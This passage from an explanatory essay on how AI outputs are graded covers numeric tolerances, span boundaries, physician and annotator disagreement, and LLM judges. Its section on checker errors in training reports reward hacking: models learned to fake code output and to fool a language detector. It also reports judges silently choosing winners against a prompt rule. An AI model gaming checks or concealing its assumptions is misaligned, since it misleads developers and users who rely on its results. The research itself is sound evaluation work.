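If the response is off by one, |a − g| is 1, and the condition becomes |g| ≥ 10,000. The checker therefore accepts 10,001 for 10,000, a relative error of 0.0001, but rejects 1,001 for 1,000, a relative error of 0.001. The overall acceptance rate of 16% in the audit obscures this threshold, because the checker accepted all 206 off-by-one answers where the gold answer was 10,000 or more and none of the 1,081 where it was smaller.

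If the correct value is 10,000, an answer of 10,001 is wrong for a sum of whole numbers but good as an estimate of a lorry's weight in kilograms. A criterion worded only as "gives the correct value" doesn't specify how much error is allowed, so the tolerance is a reference point too.

A relative tolerance also shrinks to nothing near zero. If the true temperature change is 0.01 degrees, a tolerance of 5% rejects 0.011. *TerraBench* (2026), a benchmark on Earth-system data, avoids this by taking the largest of three tolerances:

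tolerance = max(fixed amount, share × |g|, minimum for that quantity)

If the fixed amount is 0.5, the share is 1% and the minimum is smaller, the tolerance is 0.5 for a gold answer of 10 and 10 for a gold answer of 1,000. The benchmark also has a partial-credit score that gives half credit to a response that misses by twice the tolerance and a quarter to one that misses by three times the tolerance.

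Often no authority specifies the tolerance. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of calculations in medical physics, found no grading tolerance in the documents that govern the field. It changed the inputs of each problem by up to 0.05% and measured how far the answer moved, which gave a tolerance of 1% for most types of problem, 0.5% for the calibration of radiotherapy beams and 2% for radioactive decay.

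They then tested whether those tolerances would catch 97 known kinds of mistake. When a mistake typically changed the answer by at least twice the tolerance, the grader rejected 71% to 100% of the wrong answers. When the typical change was smaller than the tolerance, it rejected at most 48%. In one set of calibration problems, it never detected that a required correction was missing. Any tolerance wide enough to allow for rounding will also allow mistakes of the same size.

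How much a wider tolerance raises scores depends on how strict the original tolerance was. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, graded six models on 670 problems in atmospheric science. Widening the tolerance from 5% to 20% raised their scores by only 1.9 to 3.4 percentage points. But in *QCBench* (2025), a chemistry benchmark, relaxing a strict tolerance raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from about 33% to about 66%, and Llama 3.3 70B's from about 17% to about 43%.

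Rounding probably explains much of the difference. Rounding to two significant figures changes a number by less than 5%, so a correct answer rounded this way passes at a 5% tolerance. A wider tolerance mostly lets through answers that are wrong for some other reason. With a tighter one, some rounded answers fail. For example, 1.3 differs from 1.27 by 2.4%, so it fails at a 2% tolerance.

A stricter tolerance can also change comparisons between models, because some round more than others. In *WirelessBench* (2026), GPT-4o scored 68.0% with the benchmark's usual tolerances and 51.8% with a tolerance of 0.1%. An agent that used tools to calculate fell only from 84.6% to 79.1%, so its lead grew from 17 points to 27. The order of the models stayed the same here and mostly the same in *QCBench*, but GPT-4o would meet a criterion such as "within 20 points of the best system" only with the usual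 tolerances.

A single tolerance rule may not suit every question in a benchmark. The LLM judge's instructions for SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, required a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the gold answer. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) replaced that rule with an accepted range for each question, so the judge no longer has to infer the required precision from how the gold answer is written.

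### Where a span begins and ends

Graders who mark passages in a text also need to know how much text counts as one item. Suppose two annotators are marking personal data in a message from "Dr. Anna Berg". One marks all three words and the other marks only "Anna Berg". Both have found the name, but a program that looks for identical spans (stretches of text with a given start and end) records no match.

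Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026), in *Same Output, Different Gold*, studied this kind of labelling in 24,939 customer-service texts in six languages. Two annotators independently marked nearly every text and gave each span a type, such as name or phone number. The measure of agreement is the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × matching spans / (spans marked by A + spans marked by B)

If both annotators mark the same three items but one of them leaves the country code out of a phone number, F1 is 2 × 2 / (3 + 3), or 67%. (Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha don't fit this task well, because annotators can start and end a span anywhere, which leaves the number of chances to agree undefined.)

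Agreement was 79.6 points when the start, end and type all had to match, and 82.2 points when the type didn't matter. When both annotators marked exactly the same span, they gave it the same type 95.6% to 97.6% of the time, depending on the language. Types therefore explain little of the disagreement. Kulshreshtha and colleagues attribute most of it to boundaries, such as whether a title belongs to a name. But their measure gives no credit for partial overlap, so they can't distinguish a span with a different boundary from one that an annotator missed. The type agreement figures also cover only the spans that matched, which may have been the easier ones.

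A gold answer adopts one annotator's boundary, sometimes by accident. When annotators A and B disagreed and nobody adjudicated, the system that assembled the gold labels kept A's version 98.7% of the time. An expert later labelled a sample of the texts from scratch. A scored 91.6 points and B scored 88.8 against the original gold labels, but they scored almost the same against the expert's labels, at 86.7 and 86.8.

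Part of A's original lead came from comparing A's labels with copies of themselves. On the 135 texts where the gold labels matched neither annotator, the lead was also close to zero, but that sample is too small to show how much of the effect would remain. A benchmark built on those gold labels would still favour any model that placed its boundaries where A did.

Merging categories can hide disagreement without resolving it. Before release, the same system put national identity numbers and tax numbers into one class, so annotators who had confused the two would appear to agree.

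### What checker errors do to training

Developers train models to reason by having them answer the same question several times and using a checker's verdicts as the reward. Unlike the human trainers whose praise faded as the dog improved, a checker applies the same rule throughout. That makes its mistakes predictable, and a model can learn to exploit or avoid them. Two rates describe the mistakes:

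false positive rate = wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers

false negative rate = correct answers rejected / all correct answers

If grading mistakes are random, the average reward for a wrong answer is the false positive rate, and the average for a correct answer is 1 minus the false negative rate. With rates of 10% and 20%, those averages are 0.1 and 0.8. The gap between them is 0.7 instead of 1, so the model still learns, but more slowly.

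Checkers that follow fixed rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report false negative rates of 7% to 14% on mathematics and 42% to 65% on general science questions. Science answers are more likely to include units, which may partly explain the higher rate, though the survey gives no breakdown.

The best-known count of false negatives comes from *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025). Two LLMs regraded 226,000 maths responses that a common checker had rejected. Both judged 38.5% of them correct, and a manual check of 200 of these found only one mistake.

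This figure is a share of the rejected answers, so it differs from a false negative rate, which is a share of the correct ones. Suppose a checker rejects 400 of 1,000 responses, and 154 of those (38.5%) are correct. If the 600 it accepts are all correct, the false negative rate is 154 / 754, or 20%. If it instead rejects 800, of which 308 (again 38.5%) are correct, and the 200 it accepts are all correct, the rate is 308 / 508, or 61%.

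Some of these false negatives also depend on interpretation. Xu and colleagues list "18.8" for a gold answer of "18.8°" and "1.3%" for "1.27%" among the correct answers that checkers reject. The finance judge described above, which requires an exact match when a question doesn't mention rounding, would probably reject "1.3%" too. Differences in units and rounding are only two of the 31 causes listed, and the most common were differences in language, formatting (which includes units) and notation.

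Rejecting correct answers wastes training questions, since a question has no effect when every attempt at it gets the same reward. Early in training, the checker marked every attempt wrong on 50% of the questions, while the LLMs did so on only 35%.

TinyV is a small LLM that reviews every answer the checker rejects. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 54.5% across four maths benchmarks after training with TinyV and 51.8% after training without it. Most of the gain came from one benchmark, which the researchers had built from answers that are hard to check. Accuracy on that benchmark rose from 58.6% to 68.7%, while scores on the other three changed by between −1.2 and +1.0 points. The training questions were ones on which the checker had made mistakes, so the benefit would probably be smaller with ordinary training data.

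False positives can do far more damage. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models to add and subtract decimals such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and put deliberate errors into the checker. An exact checker then graded the trained models on 500 new questions:

| Error in the training checker | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
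| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the gold answer | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |

After about 50 of 500 training steps, nearly every answer was within the 10% tolerance and earned the full reward, so nothing pushed the models towards the exact sum. The "python" rule was worse because the models learned to write what looked like computer code and then make up its output.

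The size of the tolerance didn't predict how much it hurt the models' accuracy. When Egashira and colleagues halved the accepted range to cover only answers above the gold answer, or only those below it, the checker accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but the models ended up less accurate than with the full range. The researchers suggest that a one-sided range pushes a model to overestimate or underestimate.

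A further test started from a model that already followed instructions and could produce nearly correct sums. The model's accuracy collapsed at every tolerance tested except 0.0001, the value used by the cascade in Xin's audit, and even there it levelled off. With the original two models, using an exact checker in one training step in ten mostly repaired the harm from the 10% tolerance.

These acceptances are false positives only because the task called for exact sums. If the developer had wanted estimates within 10%, the same checker would have been correct, and the models would have learned what the developer intended. A developer who copies a tolerance from a measurement task into an arithmetic task trains models toward a different goal, even though the question is the same.

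Gupta and Joshi reach a similar conclusion about checker errors in general. In their survey, the type of error mattered more than its frequency. Random errors mostly slowed learning, while false positives that a model could learn to trigger led to plateaus or collapse. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

Models can also learn to avoid false negatives. When Egashira and colleagues used a checker that rejected every answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated words that made the language detector misidentify its answers. A model trained with a checker that rejects percent signs would presumably learn to leave them out. It would then lose credit from the finance judge, because that judge treats a percentage without a sign as ambiguous.

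## How much human disagreement comes from missing information

A missing value can make graders disagree, but that doesn't show how much of their ordinary disagreement comes from missing values. Some of the best data on this come from HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 conversations, each with physician-written criteria for grading a model's reply.

OpenAI also had physicians grade replies against 34 shared criteria, marking each one as met or not met. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. A case is one criterion applied to one reply. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

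Much of the agreement on the other 77.5% could be due to chance, because 77% of all the judgments were passes. Two physicians who passed replies at random at that rate would disagree on 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). Chance-corrected agreement is a little under 0.4.

Physicians also disagreed in a version of HealthBench adapted to Japan. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) replaced foreign emergency numbers, drugs and guidelines with Japanese ones, so the country was clear. Two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 judgments, with a kappa of 0.51. (Kappa is higher here despite similar raw agreement because chance agreement was only about 50%.) Nobody measured physicians' agreement on the unadapted criteria, so the effect of specifying the country is unknown.

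### Physicians, criteria and everything else

Borgohain and Mariathas split the variance of the grades with a simple model:

grade = average + physician's leniency + criterion's easiness + remainder

A pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0.

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The physicians were about equally strict. The variance in leniency between them was 0.0043, a standard deviation of 0.066, so a physician one standard deviation more lenient than average passes about 7 more replies in 100. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

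The criterion affects whether a reply passes more than whether physicians disagree about it. Suppose two criteria are equally common, and physicians grading independently pass 90% of replies on one and 10% on the other. Knowing which criterion applies then explains 64% of the variance in grades. But two physicians disagree 18% of the time on either criterion (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), so knowing the criterion explains none of the variance in disagreement. In HealthBench, the criterion explained 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in disagreement, depending on how Borgohain and Mariathas measured it.

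They interpret the remaining variation in grades as noise, either in how a physician responds to a particular case or in how the same physician judges from one day to the next. But that variation also includes differences between replies that everybody recognises. If two physicians both pass a good reply and both fail a bad one, the grades vary even though the physicians agree.

The published figures allow a rough correction. With pass/fail grades, the variance within a case is half the rate at which pairs of graders disagree, or 0.22 / 2 = 0.11. Subtracting the variance due to differences in physicians' leniency leaves about 0.106. Disagreement about particular cases therefore makes up about 59% of the total variance. The other 23 percentage points of the remainder come mostly from differences between replies on which physicians agree.

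Very little predicted which cases the physicians would disagree on. No two medical specialties differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons, and HealthBench's conversation topic labels explained almost none of the remaining variation. Evaluative wording in a criterion was associated with more disagreement, but the model that included it explained only 1.2% of the variation.

Borgohain and Mariathas also tried to predict disputes from features such as the reply's length and the criterion's wording. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen disputed case above a randomly chosen undisputed one. Random guessing would score 0.5. These features scored 0.58, and numerical representations of the full text scored 0.485.

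### Missing context and uncertain medicine

In a separate group decision, physicians had recorded what kind of uncertainty some of the conversations involved. Uncertainty is reducible if supplying missing context or clarifying an ambiguous phrase could resolve it, and irreducible if medicine has no settled answer.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|---|
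| Reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |

Reducible uncertainty multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55 (95% confidence interval 2.13 to 3.06). Irreducible uncertainty multiplied them by 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25), so a modest effect is still possible. In another set of labels, physicians also disagreed more often when the conversation lacked enough context (35.3% of cases) than when it had enough (25.8%).

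This is roughly what we'd expect if physicians made different assumptions about missing details. Suppose a user writes, "I've had two days of fever in the house, do we need a doctor?" and the model recommends rest and fluids. The criterion is "recommends a suitable level of care". A physician who pictures a healthy adult passes the reply, and one who pictures a newborn fails it. The missing detail here is the patient's age, as it was the starting risk or the date in earlier examples.

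But the gap is in the conversation rather than the criterion, so it needs a different fix. OpenAI can't always fill the gap, because some HealthBench conversations leave out details on purpose. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the benchmark's seven themes as testing whether a model notices that important details are missing and asks for them. Adding the patient's age to such a conversation would remove the need to ask. A rubric writer could instead specify what the reply has to do when the age is unknown.

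The HealthBench result is therefore only indirect evidence about criteria with missing values. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark based on patient records, provides more direct evidence, though from LLM judges. The judges disagreed most about criteria that an expert audit had flagged as under-specified, including one about a heart-failure treatment whose suitability depends on the era.

### Three per cent of the variance, or three disputes in ten

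Borgohain and Mariathas stress that the type of uncertainty explains only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. Reducible uncertainty doubles the rate of disagreement, but physicians still agreed on 72% of the cases with it and disagreed on 13% of the cases with none, so the label is a poor predictor of whether they will disagree on any single case.

A rubric writer may care more about how many disputes would disappear. The 8,526 cases in the table include about 1,636 disputes. If the 3,420 cases with reducible uncertainty had the same disagreement rate as those with no uncertainty (0.132 instead of 0.280), there would be about 506 fewer disputes, a drop of 31%. The 3% and 31% figures come from the same data, but 3% makes missing information sound far less important. The 31% figure also depends on a stronger assumption, that the missing information caused the extra disagreement.

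The number of graders limits both figures. In 94.1% of the cases, exactly two physicians gave a grade, so nearly every dispute is one vote against one. Two physicians can disagree on a case that would split their colleagues evenly or on one where nine in ten would give the same grade, and one pair of grades can't show which. Which two physicians graded a case is partly luck, which no feature of the conversation can predict.

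### Could the criteria explain the contrast?

The conversations with missing context may also have had different criteria from the others. The three groups in the table have an average disagreement rate of 19.2%, the same as HealthBench's theme on responding under uncertainty, so they probably make up that theme. *MeditronFO* (2026), a report on training medical models, describes the 34 criteria as "cluster-level", meaning that each applies to a whole group of conversations.

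If each kind of uncertainty had its own criteria, the contrast between them might partly reflect differences in the criteria. Physicians might grade replies to incomplete questions on "asks for the missing details" and replies to unsettled medical questions on "says that the evidence is uncertain". They could find it harder to agree on whether a model asked for enough details than on whether it admitted uncertainty. The regression behind the odds of 2.55 includes the type of uncertainty but not the criterion.

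With only a few criteria in each group, differences between criteria alone could produce much of the gap between the 28.0% and 13.2% disagreement rates. The criterion accounts for only 3.9% of the variance in whether a case is disputed, but the type of uncertainty accounts for even less, 3.4%. A share of 3.9% means that disagreement rates differ between criteria with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, so the 14.8-point gap is less than two standard deviations.

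The narrow confidence interval doesn't rule this out, because it accounts for similarities between cases from the same conversation but not between cases with the same criterion. When Borgohain and Mariathas accounted for shared criteria in their analysis of wording, criterion length and reply length were no longer significant predictors.

The 34 criteria have only 30 different wordings. If any of the repeated wordings appear in more than one of the three groups, researchers could compare disagreement rates for the same wording across those groups. A more convincing test would be an experiment in which physicians grade the same reply on the same criterion, but only half of them are told the patient's age.

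Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, found no detectable gain in agreement between LLM judges after a model rewrote the HealthBench criteria they disagreed on most. We'd expect this if the disagreement comes from the conversations rather than the criteria, but it could also mean the rewrites were poor.

### Physicians who see the same question and answer it differently

A study with more graders per case gives reason to doubt that missing information is the main cause of disagreement. In *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026), five emergency physicians judged how urgently each of 667 patients needed care. The options were monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now. Unlike the HealthBench graders, these physicians could also choose two neighbouring levels if both seemed defensible.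 Their answers still differed enough for the researchers to label 217 cases (33%) as ambiguous.

For 20 of the most disputed cases, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the panel's ratings and asked it what the physicians were disagreeing about. Another physician rated its explanations at least 4 out of 5 in every case. But the same physician agreed with the panel's median rating in only 6 cases and with GPT-5.4's own choice in 10.

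Linzmayer and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise the same clinical question but resolve it differently. If so, their disagreement reflects clinical judgment rather than a difference in reading. The evidence is thin, because the reviewer was judging a model's explanation and nobody asked the original five physicians what they had considered. The physicians may also have disagreed about a fact missing from the patient's message.

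### Why people prefer different replies

Outside medicine, *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied why people disagree about which of two chatbot replies is better. It used two datasets, MultiPref, which has 10,000 pairs of replies with four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators per pair. Annotators' preferences clearly diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

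The researchers developed ten categories of disagreement from 100 disputed pairs in each dataset. To test the categories, three of the researchers labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, and they could assign more than one cause to a pair.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
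| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One reply complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

In one underspecified task, the user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a database program). One reply described the server in the first person, while the other printed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are reasonable readings of the request, and an annotator who expects one will mark down the other.

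Underspecified tasks therefore affect about a fifth of the disputed pairs, which is 8% of all pairs in MultiPref and 5% in HelpSteer2. Clearer tasks would not resolve all of these disputes, because many pairs have more than one cause of disagreement. The percentages in each column add up to about 160%, or an average of 1.6 causes per pair.

However, a fifth may be too low an estimate for missing information in general. Zhang and colleagues use "complexity" for disputes over replies that assume different levels of expertise. Some of those disputes would presumably end if the prompt said that the reader was a physics student. Instructions to annotators could likewise specify a preferred length. Disagreement over length comes from missing information if whoever commissioned the ratings had a length in mind, and is otherwise a matter of taste.

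The researchers agreed only moderately on the causes. Kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when the full list of causes had to match, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 and 0.62 with partial credit for overlapping lists. They also inferred the causes from the prompts and replies, so the percentages describe possible reasons for the annotators' disagreement, which may differ from the actual ones.

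### Noise or information

Zhang and colleagues argue from their results against treating disagreement as noise. Developers commonly take a majority vote or discard disputed items, assuming that each item has one right answer and that dissenting annotators are mistaken. Others hold that many disagreements are informative, a view that Jayaweera and Dorr (2025) trace through several earlier works in *From Disagreement to Understanding*. Aroyo and Welty (2015) argued that disagreement can come from the content, the guidelines or the annotators. Plank (2022) put quotation marks around "problem" when writing about the problem of human label variation.

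There is good evidence that some disagreement is noise. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) tested whether a fact-checking note written for one social media post also applies to another. Two annotators disagreed on 48 of 186 note-post pairs, and the researchers attributed 13 of these disagreements (27%) to reading or attention errors, such as overlooking a keyword. Another 21 involved differences in interpretation or background knowledge, including what period a post referred to. The annotators resolved their disagreements through discussion.

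People also disagree with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline finding, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. No physician in HealthBench graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement between its physicians comes from this kind of inconsistency rather than from stable differences of opinion.

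But noise can't be the whole explanation. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), cited by Jayaweera and Dorr, found that when annotators judge whether one sentence follows from another, their disagreements form reproducible patterns. Random slips alone wouldn't make a new group of annotators split in the same way on the same sentences. In the toxicity dataset *ToxiREX*, annotators chose exactly the same answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and marked answers that could both be right, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining differences were subjective.

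Another test is whether disagreement can be predicted, and the evidence is mixed. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict both the average and the spread of people's ratings of a reply. The best of these detected strongly disputed pairs with an AUC of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2, while ordinary reward models scored below 0.5 on both. In HealthBench, the full text did not help predict disagreement. Disputes over chatbot style may be easier to predict than disputes over medical advice.

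*Diverging Preferences* can't show how much disagreement is noise, because none of its ten categories covers careless annotation. Its "Errors" category refers to mistakes in the chatbot's reply, which one annotator may notice and another miss. The researchers found a plausible reason for most disagreements, but when two replies differ in length and format, those differences can seem a plausible reason even if an annotator clicked the wrong button.

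Unstated reference points only partly fit either position. If graders keep to their own readings, their disagreement is reproducible, but it comes from a gap in the rubric rather than from different views of the work. A majority vote hides that gap. A model can learn systematic variation of this kind, as *Beyond Consensus* notes, but it would be learning how graders guess what the rubric writer meant.

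Jayaweera and Dorr make a similar exception. They want researchers to preserve disagreement caused by ambiguous text, but consider gaps in the guidelines a flaw that clearer instructions can fix. One of their examples involves time. In the first text, someone wakes up, sets off for the subway and decides halfway there to walk to work. In the second, the person wakes up early and decides to walk instead of taking the subway. Annotators who place the second text's decision before the journey find a contradiction, while those who place it during the journey don't. Jayaweera and Dorr note that researchers have no established method for separating disagreement caused by gaps in the guidelines from disagreement caused by ambiguous text.

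Survey researchers have a technique for part of this problem, called anchoring vignettes: short fixed cases that everybody rates along with the item of interest. They developed it because people asked to rate their own health, for example, may compare themselves with different reference groups, such as people their own age or the population as a whole. The same idea works for graders. Suppose Ana gives an answer 4 out of 5 for clarity and Ben gives it 2. Both also rate two fixed answers, one rough and one polished:

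| Grader | Rough answer | Answer being graded | Polished answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Ben | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Ana and Ben both place the answer between the two fixed ones, so the difference of 2 points comes from how they use the scale. If Ben had scored the fixed answers 3 and 5, his 2 would put the answer below the rough fixed answer, and he and Ana would disagree about the work itself. The method assumes that Ana and Ben see the fixed answers the same way, and that each applies the same standard to all three answers.

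For a pass/fail criterion, the fixed cases need to be ones where the possible readings lead to opposite verdicts, such as the answer reporting a fall in risk from 4% to 3%. HealthBench has no cases that every physician graded, since at most five physicians graded any one case.

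## How LLM judges fill gaps without saying so

A human grader who doesn't know which kind of risk reduction a criterion means can ask whoever wrote it. An LLM judge usually gets a single prompt and has to return a verdict. It has to pick one reading of "reports a risk reduction above 20%" to grade the fall from 4% to 3% as "pass" or "fail". If it replies "pass", nobody can tell from that alone whether the answer passes on both readings or only on the one the judge used.

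*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* uses the term "ambiguity collapse" for when a model picks one of several legitimate interpretations of a term, bypassing the discussion and justification people normally use to settle such questions. People also resolve ambiguous terms all the time, but the paper argues that models differ in scale, in how readily users treat their output as final, and in the lack of an identifiable author or a way to appeal. For example, if a manager who cares most about leadership asks a model which applicant is the most "qualified", the model may rank applicants by likely productivity and return only a name, so the manager can't tell which criterion it used.

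The argument is conceptual and includes no measurements. It also excludes terms that clearly have one correct sense, so it applies better to contested words such as "harmful" than to missing units, because the rubric writer probably had a specific unit in mind.

### When a rubric doesn't decide the winner

In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how judges behave when a rubric lists criteria but doesn't give their weights. In their example, a user asks how to get to campus. Answer A suggests walking or taking the bus and adds that walking is free. Answer B briefly recommends one option.

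| Criterion | A | B | Weighting 1 | Weighting 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Winner | | | A, 0.70 to 0.30 | B, 0.70 to 0.30 |

The rubric permits both weightings, so two graders could agree on every score in the table and still choose different winners.

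To test whether a rubric decides a comparison, let x₁ to x_d be the differences between the two answers on each criterion (1 if A is better, −1 if B is better, 0 if they are equal). Then find the lowest and highest values that

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_dx_d

can take under all the permitted weightings. If both are above zero, A wins. If both are below zero, B wins. Otherwise the rubric doesn't decide. In the example, the interval runs from −0.40 to +0.40. If the rubric said that the first two criteria together carry at least 60% of the weight, A would lead by at least 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the rubric would decide the comparison.

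Pan and colleagues use the term "silent value completion" for cases where a judge picks a winner that the rubric doesn't determine, without stating the assumption it added. The term describes the judge's output, regardless of what happened inside the model.

Those results cover only missing weights, so applying them to baselines, dates and units is an inference. The test carries over easily. A criterion decides an answer if every permitted reading gives the same verdict, so "above 20%" decides a fall in risk from 50% to 10% (40 percentage points, or 80%) but not the fall from 4% to 3% (1 percentage point, or 25%). It is less certain that judges behave the same way, because a judge that lacks weights can count criteria instead, and a missing baseline may not offer such an obvious default. But judges seem to fill other gaps, as when they treated "no replacement recorded" as if no newer document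 existed.

### Unsupported winners in TradeoffBench

Pan and colleagues built a benchmark, TradeoffBench, from simple generated tasks such as saying which of two numbers is larger. Five yes-or-no criteria cover correctness, completeness, format, length and the use of a required word. In one pair of answers, both correctly say that 66 is larger than 11, but only A includes all the required supporting facts and only B is short enough.

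In the main test, the judges saw only a list showing which answer each criterion favoured, not the answers themselves, so they couldn't make mistakes by misreading them. The prompt also gave them a complete rule: choose an answer only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and otherwise report that the two are equal or that the comparison is undetermined. It explicitly banned weights, priorities and majority votes.

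Six open-weight models judged 4,200 pairs of answers without step-by-step reasoning. They made no mistakes on the 2,566 pairs with a clear winner or the 289 with equal scores. On the 1,345 conflicts, where each answer was better in some respect, all six sometimes named a winner anyway.

| Judge | Conflicts where it named a winner | Conflicts where it named the same winner in both orders |
|---|---|---|
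| Mistral Small 24B | 119 (9%) | 0 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 140 (10%) | 102 |
| OLMo Hybrid 7B | 237 (18%) | 62 |
| Phi-4 14B | 301 (22%) | 165 |
| Qwen3 8B | 345 (26%) | 72 |
| GLM-4 9B | 1,091 (81%) | 176 |

For the last column, the researchers repeated the test with the labels A and B swapped. Only 577 of the 2,233 unsupported choices, about a quarter, stayed the same. On 766 pairs, GLM-4 chose whichever answer was labelled A in both orders, which is position bias. But all 577 stable choices went to the answer that won on more criteria, although the prompt had prohibited majority voting.

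These figures show judges breaking a rule that told them to hold back, but most prompts contain no such rule. When Pan and colleagues simply asked which answer was better overall and allowed a tie, the same six models picked a winner in 97% to 100% of the 849 conflicts. These verdicts broke no rule, but each still depended on a trade-off that the rubric didn't contain, and the output format left no room to mention it.

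### What reasoning fixes

Reasoning almost eliminated the rule-breaking. Pan and colleagues tested three models, two of them from the first test, on every possible combination of five criterion results. Each combination appeared in both orders, in three formats and with three random seeds. Without reasoning, the models named an unsupported winner in 2,075 of the 9,720 judgments where criteria conflicted (21%). With reasoning, they did so twice. In one case the model overlooked a criterion, and in the other it acknowledged a four-to-one conflict and then chose the majority's side. The models with reasoning also got all 3,402 clear cases right, so they weren't just refusing to choose.

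The researchers then gave the texts of the answers to OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, a much stronger reasoning model. It judged 200 conflicts in both orders, for a total of 400 presentations. With the explicit rule, it never named a winner. In a second condition, the researchers left trade-offs out of the prompt and asked for a comparison on each criterion and an overall verdict. The model could explain its answer and could give "undetermined" as the verdict. It named a winner in 176 presentations (44%), even though its comparisons showed a conflict every time.

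The judge didn't state the assumption behind its choice in 119 of the 176, or 29.8% of all 400 presentations. The coding was generous, since any reason that linked the choice to a particular criterion counted as a stated assumption, but "A is better overall" did not. In 52 of the 119, the judge gave no explanation at all.

The majority of criteria again predicted the choices. GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 5% of presentations when each answer won on one criterion, 66% when the split was two to one, and 96% when it was four to one. When the split was uneven and the model named a winner, it always chose the answer that won on more criteria.

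The prompt allowed an explanation without requiring one, and the two conditions differed in output format as well as in the rule. The 29.8% figure may also be too high for ordinary use, because the tasks were artificial. On real chatbot replies from MultiPref, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 36 of the 37 presentations where it reported a conflict, but it left its assumption unstated in only 6 of them. It filled the gap more often than on the artificial tasks, and when it did, it stated its assumption more often.

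Reasoning helps a judge apply a rule stated in the prompt, because the judge only has to check each criterion, notice that they conflict and report the verdict the rule prescribes. If the prompt gives no rule, more reasoning will only confirm the conflict. Similarly, a judge can't work out by careful calculation which kind of risk reduction "above 20%" refers to.

A judge that reasons can make a better guess about what the writer meant. For example, it might rule out the absolute reading because no treatment for the disease could meet it. That guess would often be right, but it is still an assumption, and anyone checking the grade needs to know that the judge made it.

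### Stating the assumption

Pan and colleagues propose identified-first evaluation, which separates three questions. Does the rubric determine the result of the comparison? If not, what assumption did the evaluator add? Does the result match the judgment of the person whose preferences the evaluation is meant to reflect?

The researchers tested their method on HUMAINE, a dataset in which people scored pairs of chatbot answers on four criteria and also chose an overall winner. Under the strict rule, an answer wins if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and this decided 78.0% of 30,425 comparisons. The researchers then required each criterion to carry between 20% and 40% of the weight. With those limits, an answer that wins on three criteria and loses on one is ahead under every permitted weighting, by 0.6 to 0.4 in the worst case. An answer that wins on two, loses on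 one and ties on one could only tie overall, at 0.4 each, so that comparison remains undecided.

The declared range raised the share of decided comparisons to 80.5%. Where people had chosen an overall winner, the added decisions contradicted that choice 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for decisions under the strict rule. Stating the assumption let the researchers measure how often it was wrong.

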